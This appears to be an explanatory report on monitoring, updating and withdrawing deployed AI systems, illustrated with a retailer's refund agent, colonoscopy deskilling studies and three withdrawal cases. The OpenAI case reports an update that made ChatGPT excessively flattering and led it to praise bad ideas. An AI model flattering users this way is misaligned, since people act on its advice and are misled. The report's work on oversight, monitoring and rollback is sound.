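Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to make confidence respond faster. They start with a safety case and attach a measurable indicator to a claim, such as the claim that the detector finds cones reliably. Confidence in the claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The monitor examines ten video frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. With g good frames and v violations,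 the three parts for that window are

belief = g/(g + v + 2), disbelief = v/(g + v + 2), uncertainty = 2/(g + v + 2).

Ten good frames give 83% belief and 17% uncertainty. Seven good frames and three violations give 58% belief, 25% disbelief and 17% uncertainty. The method adds each window of frames to the claim's existing record, then moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the window's violations. Confidence therefore rises gradually over good windows but falls immediately after a bad one.

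The method deliberately gives violations extra weight, so the resulting number is no longer an ordinary estimate of how often the detector fails. It's better suited to triggering action than to calculating expected losses. The test was also a simulation in which the software had the location of every cone. A real car has no such record to show which cones it missed, just as the retailer can't tell which refunds were wrong until someone checks.

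Herd and Heinemann suggest that safety managers act on the live figures, for example by adding human oversight when disbelief passes a threshold, while regulators review periodic summaries. To avoid switching a system on and off repeatedly, a company can wait until the drop has lasted for a minimum period before acting. Waiting works for small refunds, but for legal demands the retailer should stop the agent first and collect more evidence while it is idle.

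They also propose letting uncertainty grow when no new evidence arrives. If the retailer last tested its night-time fallback a year ago, it should now be less sure that the fallback works, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### What survives a model update

A system needs new tests after an update because the old ones measured an earlier version, but Pan and colleagues would retest only the parts the update affects. If the retailer rewrites its refund policy, it has to retest refunds but probably not answers about parcel locations. If it switches to a new model, it has to retest everything the agent does.

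Some evidence still applies when a new model replaces the old one. Tests of the code that enforces the $50 cap still show that the code works, and drills still show that staff can reopen a closed account. But the drills may not show that staff will notice the new model's mistakes, which could be less obvious. The old model's failures also make good test cases, though passing them shows only that the new model avoids those mistakes.

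The retailer can save work by running both models on the same 3,000 logged requests. If they agree on 2,970, clerks need to grade only the 30 disagreements to find out which model fails less often. Suppose the new model is right in 20 of them and the old one in 10. The new model then has ten fewer failures, which lowers the failure rate by about 0.3 percentage points. But two equally good models would split 30 disagreements at least this unevenly about one time in ten, so the retailer should grade more disagreements before relying on the improvement. Clerks will miss requests that both models get wrong in the same way unless they also check a sample of the agreements.

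Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update as a repair and comparing failure rates before and after it. The retailer can have the new model handle a small share of refunds first and keep the old one ready. To do this, the retailer needs a contract that lets it choose the model version and keeps the old one available. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the retailer may learn of the change when its failure alarm goes off.

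### When people lose the skill to take over

A fallback can weaken even while the agent works perfectly. Clerks who no longer decide refunds may forget how to do it, and r will then fall even though the software hasn't changed.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) summarises the study, which Budzyń and colleagues published the same year. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

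The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

The study can't show that the AI caused the fall. The patients before and after differed, and Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, according to The Hospitalist, which is also below the earlier rate without it. This supports Osmani's suggestion, because lost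 skill alone would not easily explain a lower rate with the AI on.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

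| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse without the AI than before they had used it. For the experienced doctors, the results were consistent with anything from a 24% drop to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a growth. The Polish estimate was a 31% drop, although that study counted adenomas of any size. The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence because it was prospective and larger, but it included only 13 doctors, and some of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was removed.

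Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. He and his Polish coauthors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 letter about that study, argues that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool takes over one. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, who wrote the letter, consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

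The evidence of lost skill is therefore weak, but the retailer can easily check for it by letting clerks decide one refund in twenty without seeing the agent's proposal, then comparing their accuracy and speed with last year's. It should also check that it still has enough clerks. If it has cut a team of 20 to 5, the remaining clerks can't take over all the agent's work, however skilled they are.

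### When the organisation can't do without the system

In a November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warn that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

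Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported a warning that removing Chinese open-weight models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, however, the chairmen use "years" to describe the general pattern set by earlier technologies. They write that replacing AI models can take months, and that tracing copies inside other products is much harder than locating equipment.

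The companies' estimates of how long it would take to replace a model vary with how they use it. DoorDash, a food delivery company, expects to need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but says it could switch models almost immediately in most other uses, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither estimate comes from a test, and DoorDash has an interest in appearing able to switch. Still, the difference suggests that the surrounding system delays withdrawal more than the model does.

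A company also can't withdraw a model it doesn't know it is using. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified it. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains. This would help any buyer who needs to withdraw a model, whether for national security or because of a newly discovered fault.

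The retailer can find out how dependent it is by switching the agent off for an hour on a quiet day, then for a full day, and recording how long customers wait.

### Three withdrawals

Three cases show how differently a withdrawal can go. They involve Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors; OpenAI's GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT in early 2025; and an AI voice bot that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had introduced to answer customers' calls.

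| | Cruise, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Commonwealth Bank, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian | An update made ChatGPT excessively flattering | The bank cut 45 jobs that it still needed |
| Time until reversal | 22 days | 3 days | About a month |
| Who acted | The state regulator | OpenAI | The bank, after its staff's union objected |
| Fallback | None, the service stopped | The previous version | The staff whose jobs it had cut |

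Cruise had already narrowed its deployment once. In August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its San Francisco fleet. This reduced the chances of an accident but didn't change the software in each car. On October 2, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, which was meant to make the situation safer, and dragged her about 20 feet.

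The regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Withdrawing the cars was easy, since they could be parked and passengers could take other taxis, but missing information delayed it. The regulator said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and that Cruise had not disclosed it. The nondisclosure also made the withdrawal harder to reverse, because a software update could correct the manoeuvre but not restore trust. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

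OpenAI finished releasing its update on April 25, 2025. Its automated evaluations and small-scale trials with users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could move quickly because it ran every copy of the model itself and still had the old version. The rollback couldn't undo any decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

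When the Commonwealth Bank announced its job cuts in July 2025, it said its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August, the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged its needs and let the affected employees keep their jobs. It could restore its fallback within weeks because it didn't have to recruit and train new people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. It had to start recruiting people again in 2025, after its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered.

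In all three cases, discovering the problem took longer than taking the first step to reverse it, and much of the crucial information came from outsiders. OpenAI's users could post what they saw within minutes, while California's regulator depended on a company that had a reason to disclose little. The retailer should therefore give customers and clerks a direct way to report mistakes to someone who can narrow the region where the agent may act and whose bonus doesn't depend on keeping it running.
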